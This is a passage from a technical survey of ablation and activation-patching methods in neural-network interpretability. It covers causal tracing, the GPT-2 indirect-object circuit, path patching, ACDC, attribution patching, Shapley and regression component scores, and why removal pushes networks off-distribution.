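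Restoring vectors near the end of the network, at the last word of the prompt, had a large effect, as expected. Meng and colleagues also found a second group of influential vectors, which they hadn't expected, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring only the layer 15 vector at that token recovered 8.7 points on average, almost half the damage. Individual prompts varied. In one about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the influential vectors were instead at "Mitsubishi", and those at "Electric" mattered little.

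They then restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. In another test, they restored an early vector while fixing that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. The early vector lost its effect, which suggests the effect depended on the MLPs. Fixing the attention outputs instead produced no such pattern.

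Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name. The restored runs more directly support the weaker claim that, by the middle layers, the vector at that position holds enough information to recover many of the answers. To test whether the weights of those MLPs store the facts, the team rewrote one middle layer's weights to insert new facts, and the model then gave the new answers. But they also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact, but not that the original fact was stored there.

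The results also depend on how the input is corrupted. With noise a third as strong, the total effect became too small for the method to be useful. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) swapped the subject for a similar one instead of adding noise, and found a much weaker peak in the middle layers.

### A circuit for choosing between two names

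In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to explain a whole behaviour instead of locating one step of it. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the model's performance as the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

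"Interpretability in the Wild" (Wang et al., 2022) first tried zero ablation and found the results noisy. It suggested that later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant, which zeroing the head also removes. It replaced activations with their means instead. This removes whatever varies across the sentences used to compute the mean and keeps whatever they have in common, so the choice of sentences determines what the ablation removes.

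Wang and colleagues removed information about the names and their repetition by replacing activations with their mean over sentences with three different, unrelated names, where no name repeats and no single completion is correct. In the original sentences, the subject's name always appears twice, so a mean over those sentences would still carry the information that some name is repeated, which the model needs to solve the task. To preserve information about grammar, they computed a separate mean for each sentence template, because the word at a given position might be a verb in one template and a noun in another.

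To find the heads involved, they worked backwards from the output with a technique called path patching. Ordinary patching of a head changes every component after it, so it can't distinguish a head that acts on the output directly from one that acts through other heads. Path patching works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the version with three unrelated names, and save all the activations.
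2. Run the original sentence again, with one chosen head set to its activation from the altered sentence and every other head held to its original activation. The MLPs recompute.
3. Save what a chosen receiver, such as a later head's query, would have been in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more, overwrite only the receiver with the saved value, and let everything after it recompute.

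With the final output as the receiver, patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads attended mostly to the indirect object and copied what they attended to, so Wang and colleagues named them name movers. Patching two other heads raised the logit difference, so those heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer. With the name movers' queries as the receiver, the search found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. It also found earlier heads that detect the repetition.

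The final circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Together they find the names in the sentence, rule out the repeated one and output the other. Wang and colleagues checked the circuit by mean-ablating all the heads outside it, as well as the circuit's heads at positions where the explanation gives them no role. The logit difference stayed within 0.46 of its original value, so the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's performance.

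That figure needs some qualification. The team never ablated the MLPs in this test, and the model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. The 87% therefore belongs to the 26 heads together with all the MLPs, whose role the paper doesn't explain. The circuit also failed the team's hardest test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks that the two still perform alike. A search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the logit differences diverge by up to 3.09. (The model also has backup heads, which take over when the name movers are ablated.)

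Better evidence comes from a prediction tested with the network's internal parts left unaltered. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, an extra sentence that repeats the indirect object's name should confuse it. Adding such a sentence raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence repeated the subject's name instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, but the result matches their account's prediction and doesn't depend on any replacement value.

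### Removing one connection at a time

Path patching removes the information carried by a connection between two components and leaves the components themselves in place. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the idea to any set of routes through a network. Take a network with two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. Its output is f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x. The input x appears four times, once for each route to the output, so we can give each appearance its own label:

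f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0.

Suppose a researcher believes that f1 does not use f0's output. Only the route from x3 passes through both layers. To test the belief, the researcher sets x3 to a different input, keeps the original input in the other three places, and checks whether the network's output changes. If it does, the belief is wrong, and the size of the change measures how wrong it is.

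Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a standard account of induction heads, which continue repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. In a small two-layer model, the routes named in the simplest version of the account explained only 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding further routes raised the figure to 48.6%, which still left more than half of the effect unexplained.

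The searches described so far took a great deal of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the removal of connections with an algorithm called ACDC. The user supplies a set of clean prompts, a set of corrupted prompts and a threshold τ. ACDC starts with the whole network, G, and works from the output back towards the input. At each component it tries the incoming connections one by one, replacing the activation that a connection carries with its value from the corrupted prompt. It removes the connection permanently if

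D(G, H without the connection) − D(G, H) < τ,

where H is what remains of the network so far. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of output probabilities is from another. A higher threshold produces a smaller circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the 68 included all five types of component in the circuit those researchers had identified.

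The algorithm was less dependable on other tasks. Its results changed with the corrupted prompts and the performance measure, and in one case with the order in which it tested the connections. Order can matter because ACDC tests each connection in a network that has already lost others. If two connections carry the same information, the algorithm can remove whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. It also tended to miss heads that make the right answer less likely. Conmy and colleagues add that the circuits they used as a reference are incomplete, so a mismatch isn't always an error in the algorithm's result.

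### Estimating the effect of a removal

Each removal requires at least one new run of the model, so removing parts one at a time takes a lot of computation in large models. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching them individually would take 2.7 billion runs for a single pair of prompts.

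Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate. The network's gradient gives the rate at which the output measure L changes when an activation e changes very slightly. Multiplying this rate by the full size of the replacement gives

estimated effect = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e.

Three passes are enough to estimate the effect of every patch: a forward pass on each of the two prompts to get the activations, and a backward pass to get the gradients at the clean activations. Nanda estimates in *Attribution Patching* that this gives a speedup of about 30,000 times for patching every head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

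The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate until the replacement value is reached. In the two-input example at (1, 1), the usual software convention gives max(0, h1 − h2) a slope of zero when h1 and h2 are equal. The gradient with respect to h2 is then 1, so the formula predicts that setting h2 to zero will lower the output from 2 to 1. The output actually rises to 4, because max(0, h1 − h2) increases from 0 to 1, a change that the zero slope leaves out.

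Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the estimated and true effects of patching connections in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27). Yet ranking connections by their estimates recovered hand-made circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. So matching those circuits is a poor test of how accurately a method measures the effects of patching. On the documentation task, using the estimates to discard some connections and then running ACDC on the rest worked better than using the estimates alone.

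Kramár and colleagues traced many of the missed components to two causes. The first is that when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one position, a tiny change to its query makes almost no difference, although a full replacement might redirect its attention entirely. Recomputing the attention weights exactly before applying the gradient fixes most of these cases. The second is that a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers can nearly cancel, so a small error in estimating either can make a substantial total effect look negligible. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the results. Even with both corrections, they recommend using the estimates as a filter and confirming the leading candidates with real patching.

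### How researchers use these tools now

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) survey the use of these methods beyond text, on models of images, speech, and combined images and text. In their demonstration, a transformer classifies sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. They ran it on a recording of rain and replaced the first MLP's output with its output for a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, making it the top answer. Replacing the output of the second or third MLP instead had the same effect on the answer, but replacing that of any later MLP did not.

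Software packages now offer the main interventions. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a library for studying reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. The library treats the preferred response as the clean input and the rejected one as the corrupted input, and offers noising (the default), denoising and zero ablation. To search for circuits faster, researchers often use a version of attribution patching based on integrated gradients instead of a single gradient. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses this method for all its circuits. Researchers also still use GPT-2 small and the two-name task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses them partly because new findings can be compared with the known circuit.

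Cirillo and colleagues list sensitivity to such choices as an open problem. A component that appears responsible for a behaviour on one set of inputs may have almost no effect on it for another set, and a small change in the threshold can produce a different circuit.

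## Are removing an input and removing a component the same operation?

All 26 methods in Covert and colleagues' framework remove inputs, but nothing in its definitions limits those inputs to pixels, words or table columns. Covert and colleagues allow a researcher to record the value of "any node in a computation graph" while features are missing, but they don't discuss removing the nodes themselves. (A computation graph is a map of a calculation, with a node for each step.)

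Removing a component can be treated as removing an input. Suppose each component of a network has a switch that is on when the component works normally and off when a researcher has ablated it. For one fixed photograph or prompt, the network's output is a function of these switches, so ablating a component removes one input of that function.

### The three choices applied to components

Let S be the set of components left on and u(S) the number recorded. A researcher still has to choose how to remove a component, what to record and how to summarise the results. Experiments from the previous sections fit this scheme:

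| Experiment | Removal | Recorded behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation of the bed unit | Zero | Accuracy on one class | Remove one component |
| Causal tracing | Activations from a run with a noised subject | Probability of the right answer | Restore one component |
| Test of the two-name circuit | Mean over other sentences | Logit difference | Keep one chosen set |
| ACDC | Activations from a corrupted prompt | Divergence from the full model | Search for a set to keep |

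A circuit is therefore the counterpart of an explanation that returns a list of important features instead of a score for each one.

To argue that the two traditions are unified, Zhang and colleagues pair occlusion with causal tracing, SHAP with Neuron Shapley, and LIME with COAR. They add a third tradition, which removes examples from the training data and retrains the model to see what changes. Gaps in their table of methods suggest new research. For instance, the table lists several alternatives to the Shapley value for input features but none for components.

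Occlusion corresponds only loosely to causal tracing. The occlusion score is u(all) − u(all without i). Causal tracing restores one vector in a corrupted run, which is closer to u(i alone) − u(none). The two results can differ greatly. In the two-input example at (1, 1), with zeros as replacements, the first formula gives x1 a score of 1 and the second gives it 4. Noising a single activation is a closer match for occlusion.

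### Shapley values for image filters

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, treated the filters of Inception-v3, an image network, as the players in Shapley's game. The network has 17,216 filters before its final layer, and the payoff u(S) was its accuracy on a batch of photographs. They removed a filter by fixing its output at the mean over a set of validation images, without retraining the network.

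No one could evaluate all 2^17,216 sets of filters, so Ghorbani and Zou removed filters one at a time in random orders and averaged the accuracy lost when each filter was removed. They stopped following an order once accuracy had fallen so low that further removals could hardly matter, and they stopped sampling filters that were clearly inside or outside the top 100. Each shortcut reduced the computation by a factor of nearly ten.

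Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values lowered test accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. When filters were ranked by a competing method based on integrated gradients, about twice as many had to be removed to reduce accuracy to chance. Ghorbani and Zou removed filters the same way when computing the scores and when testing them, so the result shows that the scores predict the damage from that particular kind of removal.

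They also scored filters in a smaller network that classified faces by gender, this time by each filter's contribution to accuracy on a set of faces balanced by gender and race. Removing the filters with the most negative scores raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%.

In these experiments, a filter resembles a column in a table more than a pixel in a photograph. The same filter processes every photograph, so it makes sense to measure its contribution to accuracy over a whole dataset, as the permutation test does for a table's columns. The pixel in the top left corner, however, may show sky in one photograph and a wall in the next.

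Other researchers have since used Shapley values at different scales. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies them to neural units, again with the network's performance as the payoff. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) applies them within a single attention head, to its query, key and value (the information the head copies).

### A linear fit to thousands of ablations

COAR, short for "component attribution via regression", does for components what LIME does for image segments. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, ablate a random set of components, record the output for one image, and repeat this many thousands of times. They then fit the formula

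output ≈ b + (the sum of w_i over the components left on),

and the coefficient w_i is component i's score. The output they record is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. They ablate a component by setting its parameters to zero.

| Network | Components | Share ablated in each run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
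| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet photographs | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% | 200,000 |

Shah and colleagues tested how well the scores predicted outputs for new random sets of ablated components. For ResNet-50, the predicted and actual outputs had an average correlation of 0.65. The correlation was only 0.34 when the scores came from ablating one filter at a time, the counterpart of occlusion, though this was the best of the four alternatives they tried.

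The comparison gives COAR an advantage, because the test sets came from the same distribution as the sets used for fitting. Each test ablated about 1,136 filters at once, whereas the one-at-a-time scores measure the effect of ablating a single filter. The result still matters to anyone who hopes to predict the effect of a large ablation by adding up the effects of single ones. When Shah and colleagues tested the small network with 15% of its filters ablated instead of the 10% used for fitting, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68. They suggest that a linear formula may not fully capture the relationship between components and output.

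The scores were accurate enough to guide changes to the network. Ablating eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters reduced its accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, while its overall accuracy held steady.

### One algorithm for words, training images and attention heads

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, went further and ran a single algorithm on all three kinds of part. ProxySPEX removes random sets of parts, records a number for each set, and trains a group of decision trees to predict the number from which parts are present. It then reads the most important parts and combinations of parts off the trees. These are three of its applications:

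| Parts | How they are removed | Recorded number | Size of the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in a film review | Placeholder token | Logit for "positive" | 256 to 512 words per review |
| Training images | Retraining without them | Margin for the right class on one test image | 50,000 images, 300,000 trained models |
| Attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Zero | Accuracy on 120 history questions | 96 heads, 5,000 sets |

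Earlier researchers had trained the 300,000 models, each on a random half of the images. For the attention heads, Butler and colleagues used the trees to decide which heads to keep and tested the reduced model on the remaining 111 history questions. It answered more of them correctly than models reduced using a linear fit or the best of 5,000 random sets. This held for groups of early, middle and late layers.

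ProxySPEX is the most direct demonstration that the two traditions can share tools. After the removals, its algorithm uses only a list of which parts were present each time and the number that resulted. It would run just as well on records of a factory's output on days when different workers were absent. Its success therefore doesn't show whether hiding a word and zeroing a head are the same kind of intervention.

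Two newer papers link removing inputs to removing components in ways that depend more on how networks work. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) ranks a language model's components by gradient descent. Each training step chooses a random number k, keeps the k components with the highest scores, and replaces the others with their activations from a second prompt. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer to the original prompt. The replacement is partial during training and complete in the final tests. The method leads a public benchmark for finding circuits, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The paper also proves that a single training step recovers, on average, a version of integrated gradients, a method that other researchers invented to explain inputs.

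In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) put tokens and components into one graph. They freeze what each attention head and MLP selects at its value in the original run, which makes the rest of the calculation linear. The graph shows how components interact, which routes information takes and how much each input token contributes. The interaction scores predicted the effects of ablation in models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the token scores passed the same test as methods designed only for tokens. But in the two-input example, freezing these selections would miss the jump to 4 when h2 is removed, as attribution patching does.

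### Keeping a component's rule or keeping its value

Removing an input and removing a component differ in how they affect the parts that remain. Setting x2 to zero at (1, 1) leaves x1 at 1, because the network doesn't compute one input from the other. But it computes most of its components from other components, so removing one changes those that come after it.

To see the problem, count the term max(0, h1 − h2) as a third component, r, so that the output is h1 + h2 + 3r. At (1, 1), h1 and h2 are both 1, r is 0, and the output is 2. Now set h2 to zero and keep the other two components. "Keeping" r could mean either of two things:

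| What the researcher keeps | r | Output |
|---|---|---|
| r's rule, recomputed from the new h2 | 1 | 4 |
| r's original value | 0 | 1 |

Keeping the value isolates the direct effect of removing h2, which lowers the output by 1. Keeping the rule gives the total effect, a rise of 2. The difference of 3 is the indirect effect, which reaches the output through r. (Meng and colleagues use "indirect effect" for something else in causal tracing. They mean the part of the subject's effect on the answer that passes through one vector.)

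Arora and colleagues build this difference into their definition of a replacement. They give a component the activation

α · (its rule applied to the altered network) + (1 − α) · (its activation on the second prompt),

where α is 1 for a component they keep and 0 for one they replace. For an input, which the network doesn't compute from anything, they use its original value in place of the rule. So a kept input stays the same, while a kept component can change.

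Neither choice for r exactly matches removal as Covert and colleagues define it, which requires that a removed part's value can no longer affect the result. If r stays at 0, the original h2 still has some influence, because the network used it to calculate that 0. If the network recomputes r, this influence disappears, but r no longer has the activation that the researcher meant to keep. ACDC, Neuron Shapley, COAR and ProxySPEX all let later components recompute. Path patching holds some of them fixed to measure one route at a time.

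A component inside a network can affect the output through other components, and tracing those paths can be a separate task. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studies how language models make a verb agree with its subject. It first identifies neurons and attention heads that matter, then uses a method similar to path patching to find which heads carry each neuron's effect. Occlusion has no such second step, because the patches of a photograph don't pass information to one another before they enter the network.

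The analogy is exact when the components are all the activations of a single layer and no information bypasses that layer. The rest of the network is then an ordinary function of those activations. Because the activations don't feed one another, keeping the rule that computes one is the same as keeping its value, and every result about input features applies to them. Ghorbani and Zou considered scoring neurons one layer at a time, but rejected it because it ignores interactions between neurons in different layers. In a transformer, information also bypasses the heads through the residual stream. Butler and colleagues' 96 heads covered three layers, so ablating a head in one layer could change the outputs of the heads they kept in the next. They also rescaled the outputs of the remaining heads in each layer to make up for the missing ones, so ablation affected the kept heads even within a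 layer.

### What patching puts in

Covering a dog in an image with a grey square hides the dog without showing the network another animal. Patching replaces an activation with one from a run on another input, so it also adds information about that input. For example, patching activations from a prompt about the Louvre into a run on a prompt about the Colosseum may lower the score for "Rome" because it removes information about the Colosseum or because it adds information about the Louvre.

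When removed parts take their values from a second prompt, removing everything amounts to running on that prompt. In *Circuit Fingerprints*, a head's "removed" query, key and value come from the corrupted prompt, so their three Shapley values add up to the difference between the head's importance on the original prompt and on the corrupted one. In Arora and colleagues' method, a model with every component replaced gives its answer to the second prompt. Scores of this kind explain why the model gave one answer rather than another.

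Patching still fits Covert and colleagues' scheme if we treat the second run as a set of default values. An image researcher could do the same by filling a hole in a photograph with the matching patch from another photograph. But researchers often choose a second prompt that resembles the first, and patching then falls short of strict removal.

Components have one practical advantage over inputs, because the network itself can produce realistic replacement values for them. Researchers can't run the process that produces photographs, so they have to take a realistic patch from the dataset or train another model to generate one. For a component, they can run the network on any suitable prompt to get a value that the component really takes, although that value may never occur together with the values of its neighbours. For example, copying h2 from a run on (0, 0) into a run on (1, 1) gives h2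 an ordinary value of 0, but no input in the data produces h1 = 1 together with h2 = 0.

### Where one component ends and another begins

Counting r as a component also changes the scores of the other two. These are the Shapley values at (1, 1) when zeros replace removed components and later components recompute:

| Components counted | h1 | h2 | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | – |
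| h1, h2 and r | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The network is the same in both rows. In the second row, h2 appears to contribute nothing, and r gets a positive score even though its activation is zero on all the data. That score comes from the one order in six where r is added after h1 but before h2, which raises the output from 1 to 4.

Input methods have a milder form of this problem, since LIME's scores depend on how it divides a picture into segments, but anyone can look at the picture and judge whether a segment makes sense. Shah and colleagues point out that a transformer's components could be whole attention blocks, single heads or individual parameters. Arora and colleagues test several divisions of the same model. One division uses the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned patterns. The patterns don't reproduce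 the activations perfectly, so Arora and colleagues count the leftover error as another component with its own score.

The choice of components is therefore a hypothesis about how the network divides its work. If the network spreads a concept over hundreds of neurons, ablating them one at a time may make every neuron look unimportant. Ablating a pattern learned by an autoencoder tests the autoencoder as well as the network.

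### From an effect to an explanation

When a grey square over a dog's face changes the label, a reader can see what was covered, but removing a filter doesn't show what the filter detects. Shapley values helped Ghorbani and Zou find a small number of filters that the network needed to recognise dumbbells. The values didn't show what each filter detected, so Ghorbani and Zou looked at the photographs that activated it most strongly. One filter responded to dumbbell shapes. Another responded to people with visible arms, probably because such people often appear in photographs of dumbbells.

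This last step is an inference from a few examples, and it can be wrong even if the ablation result is right. Wang and colleagues had to make a similar inference when they called some heads "name movers". Shah and colleagues avoid the question, saying that they aim to study how all the components jointly influence predictions, not to interpret particular ones.

### What carries over

Single effects, Shapley values, linear fits and selected subsets summarize the removal of inputs and components in exactly the same way, because they require only a number for each set of parts. Their mathematical properties hold whatever the parts are. Researchers can also record the same outputs in both cases, such as a logit or the loss over a dataset.

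To define the removal of a component, a researcher also has to say whether later components recompute their activations or keep the original ones, and which input, if any, supplies the replacement values. Otherwise, "the output with h2 removed" could be 4 or 1 in the example above.

The argument for conditional averaging doesn't carry over to internal components. For inputs, conditional averaging fills the gap with values that fit the features kept. But h1 and h2 together determine r. At (1, 1), they set it to 0, the value it already had, so conditional replacement would remove nothing. The same is true of any component that the network computes entirely from components the researcher keeps. The argument also assumes that the output is a forecast by someone who knows only some of the features, but a network with an ablated head still receives the whole prompt.

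Component researchers therefore lack the principle that Covert and colleagues use to rank replacement values for inputs. Shah and colleagues, who use zero, make a more modest claim for their choice. Under the heading "Ablation is not removal", they write that ablations systematically shift a network's activations off-distribution, and that COAR's scores predict how the output changes as a result.

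## Why does removal produce states the network never met in training?

A researcher removes a part by changing its value and leaving the other parts unchanged, but the values of different parts usually depend on one another. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and two attention heads that read the same word tend to have related outputs. The new value may be ordinary on its own, but it now appears alongside values that never accompany it in real data.

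The pair (1, 0) in the two-input example is such a combination. Training could not have determined the network's output there, because the plain sum x1 + x2, the network 2·x1 and f all fit the training data equally well.

The output can therefore change after a removal because the network has lost information it was using, or because it is responding to an odd combination of values. In the two-input example, the odd combination explains the whole change, because x2 only duplicates x1. In a real network, both causes can operate at once, and the size of the change doesn't show how much each contributed.

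### Shuffling one column of a table

Statisticians have studied this problem in the permutation test, which shuffles one column of a table. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, give the example of a table that records sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column creates records of pregnant men as often as pregnant women, and the test counts the model's errors on both. The model therefore has to extrapolate, producing outputs for a region where it had little or no training data.

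An earlier version of the paper, *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), measures the damage on artificial data where the right answer is known. The outcome is a weighted sum of ten columns plus a little noise. Columns 1 to 5 have a weight of 1, column 9 has a weight of 1.2, and the rest have weights between 0 and 1.5. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests (collections of decision trees) and small neural networks on 2,000 rows. When all the columns were independent, the permutation test ranked them correctly. When columns 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, the test ranked both above columns 3, 4 and 5, which have the same weight, and often above column 9, which has a larger weight.

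Linear models fitted to the same data kept the right order at both correlations. The fault therefore comes from combining correlated columns with a flexible model. A linear model can only extend its straight line into the empty region, and here that line is correct.

A simpler simulation shows what a random forest does in that region. The outcome is x1 plus noise, x2 has no effect on it, and the two columns have a correlation of 0.9, so the data lie close to the diagonal. Suppose a row has both values near 0.1 and the shuffle changes x2 to 0.9. The right prediction is still about 0.1. But each tree predicts by averaging the training rows that fall in the same box as the new row, and hardly any training rows are nearby. Some trees average rows from the low end of the diagonal and others average rows from the high end, so the forest's prediction moves well away from 0.1. As a result, the permutation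 test wrongly assigns importance to x2.

Neural networks failed differently. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on data of this kind, the networks' predictions disagreed far more away from the diagonal than along it. Much of what a permutation test measures in such a network is therefore due to chance in training, and another training run might not reproduce it.

Hooker and colleagues want to know how the columns relate to the outcome in the world, and treat the model as an estimate of that relationship. They distinguish this from a "model audit", which takes the model as given and describes its behaviour. Someone auditing a forest could correctly reply that its predictions change when x2 changes, but would have to add that the change occurs on rows unlike any in the data.

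The remedies Hooker and colleagues recommend all need an additional model, either one that generates values that fit the other columns or a retrained one that replaces the original predictor. The permutation test remains popular partly because it needs neither. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism about extrapolation and propose three more replacements.

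### Black squares and crossword puzzles

The odd combinations are easy to see in images. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) divided each of 10,000 photographs into 196 square patches and recorded the predictions of ResNet-50 as they blacked out more and more patches. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the picture.

On intact photographs, the network's predictions were spread roughly evenly over the categories. With half the patches blacked out at random, the predictions were concentrated in a few categories unrelated to the photographs, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network classified a picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. A photograph scattered with black squares looks something like a crossword grid, so the network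 was probably responding to the squares. Losing half a picture could make a classifier unsure, but it doesn't explain why so many different photographs were classified as crosswords.

The predictions also changed quickly when the researchers started with the least salient patches, which tend to contain background. Once they had covered a quarter of the picture, most of the ResNet's new labels were far from the old ones in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

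Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias. They also found it in several other convolutional networks, and with irregular segments as well as squares. Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, a random colour or random noise gave similar results. Very large patches reduced the bias, as did blurring, which removes only part of the information. These results apply more directly to LIME, which hides many segments at once, than to Zeiler and Fergus's original experiment, because a single grey square disturbs a photograph less than dozens of black ones.

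To measure the effect on LIME, Jain and colleagues explained the same predictions with eight different colours for the hidden patches, then compared LIME's highest-ranked patches between every pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the two lists agreed little more than random lists would. The photograph and the network were the same, so the disagreement came from the choice of colour and from chance in LIME's sampling.

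They also tested whether blacking out the highest-ranked patches changed the network's prediction faster than blacking out others. They compared LIME's ranking for that ResNet-50 with its rankings for a second ResNet-50 and for a different kind of network, and with a random ranking. Blacking out patches in each of the four orders changed the predictions at about the same rate. This result doesn't prove that LIME's ranking was worthless, because the test itself blacks out patches. If almost any set of black squares changes the prediction, the test can't distinguish a good ranking from a random one.

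### Leaving a patch out altogether

With a vision transformer, a researcher can remove an image patch without putting anything in its place. The network turns each patch into a token, adds a code for the patch's position, and passes the tokens through attention layers. Those layers accept any number of tokens, so the researcher can delete some before the attention layers and run the network on the rest, which keep their original position codes.

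Attention is well suited to handling missing inputs because each head takes a weighted average over tokens, with weights that always add up to 1. If a token is missing, the head averages over the rest. A convolutional filter computes a sum with a fixed weight for every pixel it covers, so a missing pixel still needs a value.

Jain and colleagues repeated their experiments on ViT-S, a vision transformer about the same size as ResNet-50, and deleted tokens instead of blacking out patches. The transformer's predictions stayed spread over the categories, and it usually kept its original label even when large parts of the picture were missing. When the label did change, the new one was related to the old. The researchers also removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked which other objects the networks still recognised. The transformer's list of objects changed less than the convolutional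 network's.

A network that rarely changes its prediction might simply be insensitive to removal, but the test of LIME's rankings argues against this. Deleting the patches that LIME had ranked highest for the transformer changed its predictions faster than deleting random ones or those ranked highest for ResNet-50. (LIME's explanations of the transformer also agreed perfectly across the eight colours, but only because deleting a token involves no colour.)

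When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for the transformer as well, it showed much less bias than ResNet-50, and deleting tokens reduced the bias further. The improvement therefore comes partly from the transformer itself and partly from deletion. Training ResNet-50 on pictures with half their patches blacked out also reduced its bias, but that produces a different network from the one under study.

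In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) delete one token at a time and measure the fall in confidence in the correct label, to find networks that depend on watermarks or background instead of the object. They argue that an input with a token missing "remains within the model's natural input space". Jain and colleagues' results don't support a claim this strong. A transformer trained in the usual way always receives all 196 tokens, so an input of 195 is also a departure from training, even if the network handles it well.

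### Combining activations from two runs

Patching internal activations can still put the network in a state it never met in training, even though the patched-in activations are ones the network has really produced. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use a simple geometric argument to show why in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*.

Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations on ordinary data fill a disc of radius 1 centred on zero. One run produces (1, 0) and another produces (0, 1), both on the edge of the disc. Patching the first neuron's activation from the first run into the second produces (1, 1), which is √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.41, from the centre. This state lies outside the disc, even though both of its values come from real runs.

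The paper also proves that patching between activations in a set can never leave the set if and only if the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. To build any such combination, the proof starts with an activation in the set that has the desired first value, then patches in each remaining value from another activation in the set that has it. If no patch leaves the set, the finished combination must belong to it too. Among convex sets, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes have this property. Patching can therefore leave a disc, an ellipse or a tilted box.

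The theorem establishes that some patch will leave the set, but not how often this happens. If the activations are spread evenly over the disc, a point that combines coordinates from two random points lands outside it only about 10% of the time. In the two-input example, where one value determines the other, this happens half the time. The theorem also treats every point as either possible or impossible. If activations follow a correlated bell curve, every combination is possible, but some are so rare that they may never have occurred in training.

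### How far real interventions move activations

Grant and colleagues then measured three common methods on language models.

Mean-difference patching averages activations under each of two conditions and adds the difference between the averages to an activation from a new run. Grant and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to study how the model tracks which attribute belongs to which object.

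Sparse autoencoder reconstruction replaces an activation with the autoencoder's imperfect copy of it, although nobody intends to change the information.

Distributed alignment search tests whether a network follows a proposed procedure, such as checking whether a price is above a lower limit. It looks for a rotation of the activation vector, so that each new coordinate is a mixture of neurons. It then swaps a few of the new coordinates between two runs and adjusts the rotation until the output changes as the procedure predicts. If h is the activation receiving the patch and h′ is the one supplying it, the result is

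ĥ = Q⁻¹[(I − D)Qh + DQh′],
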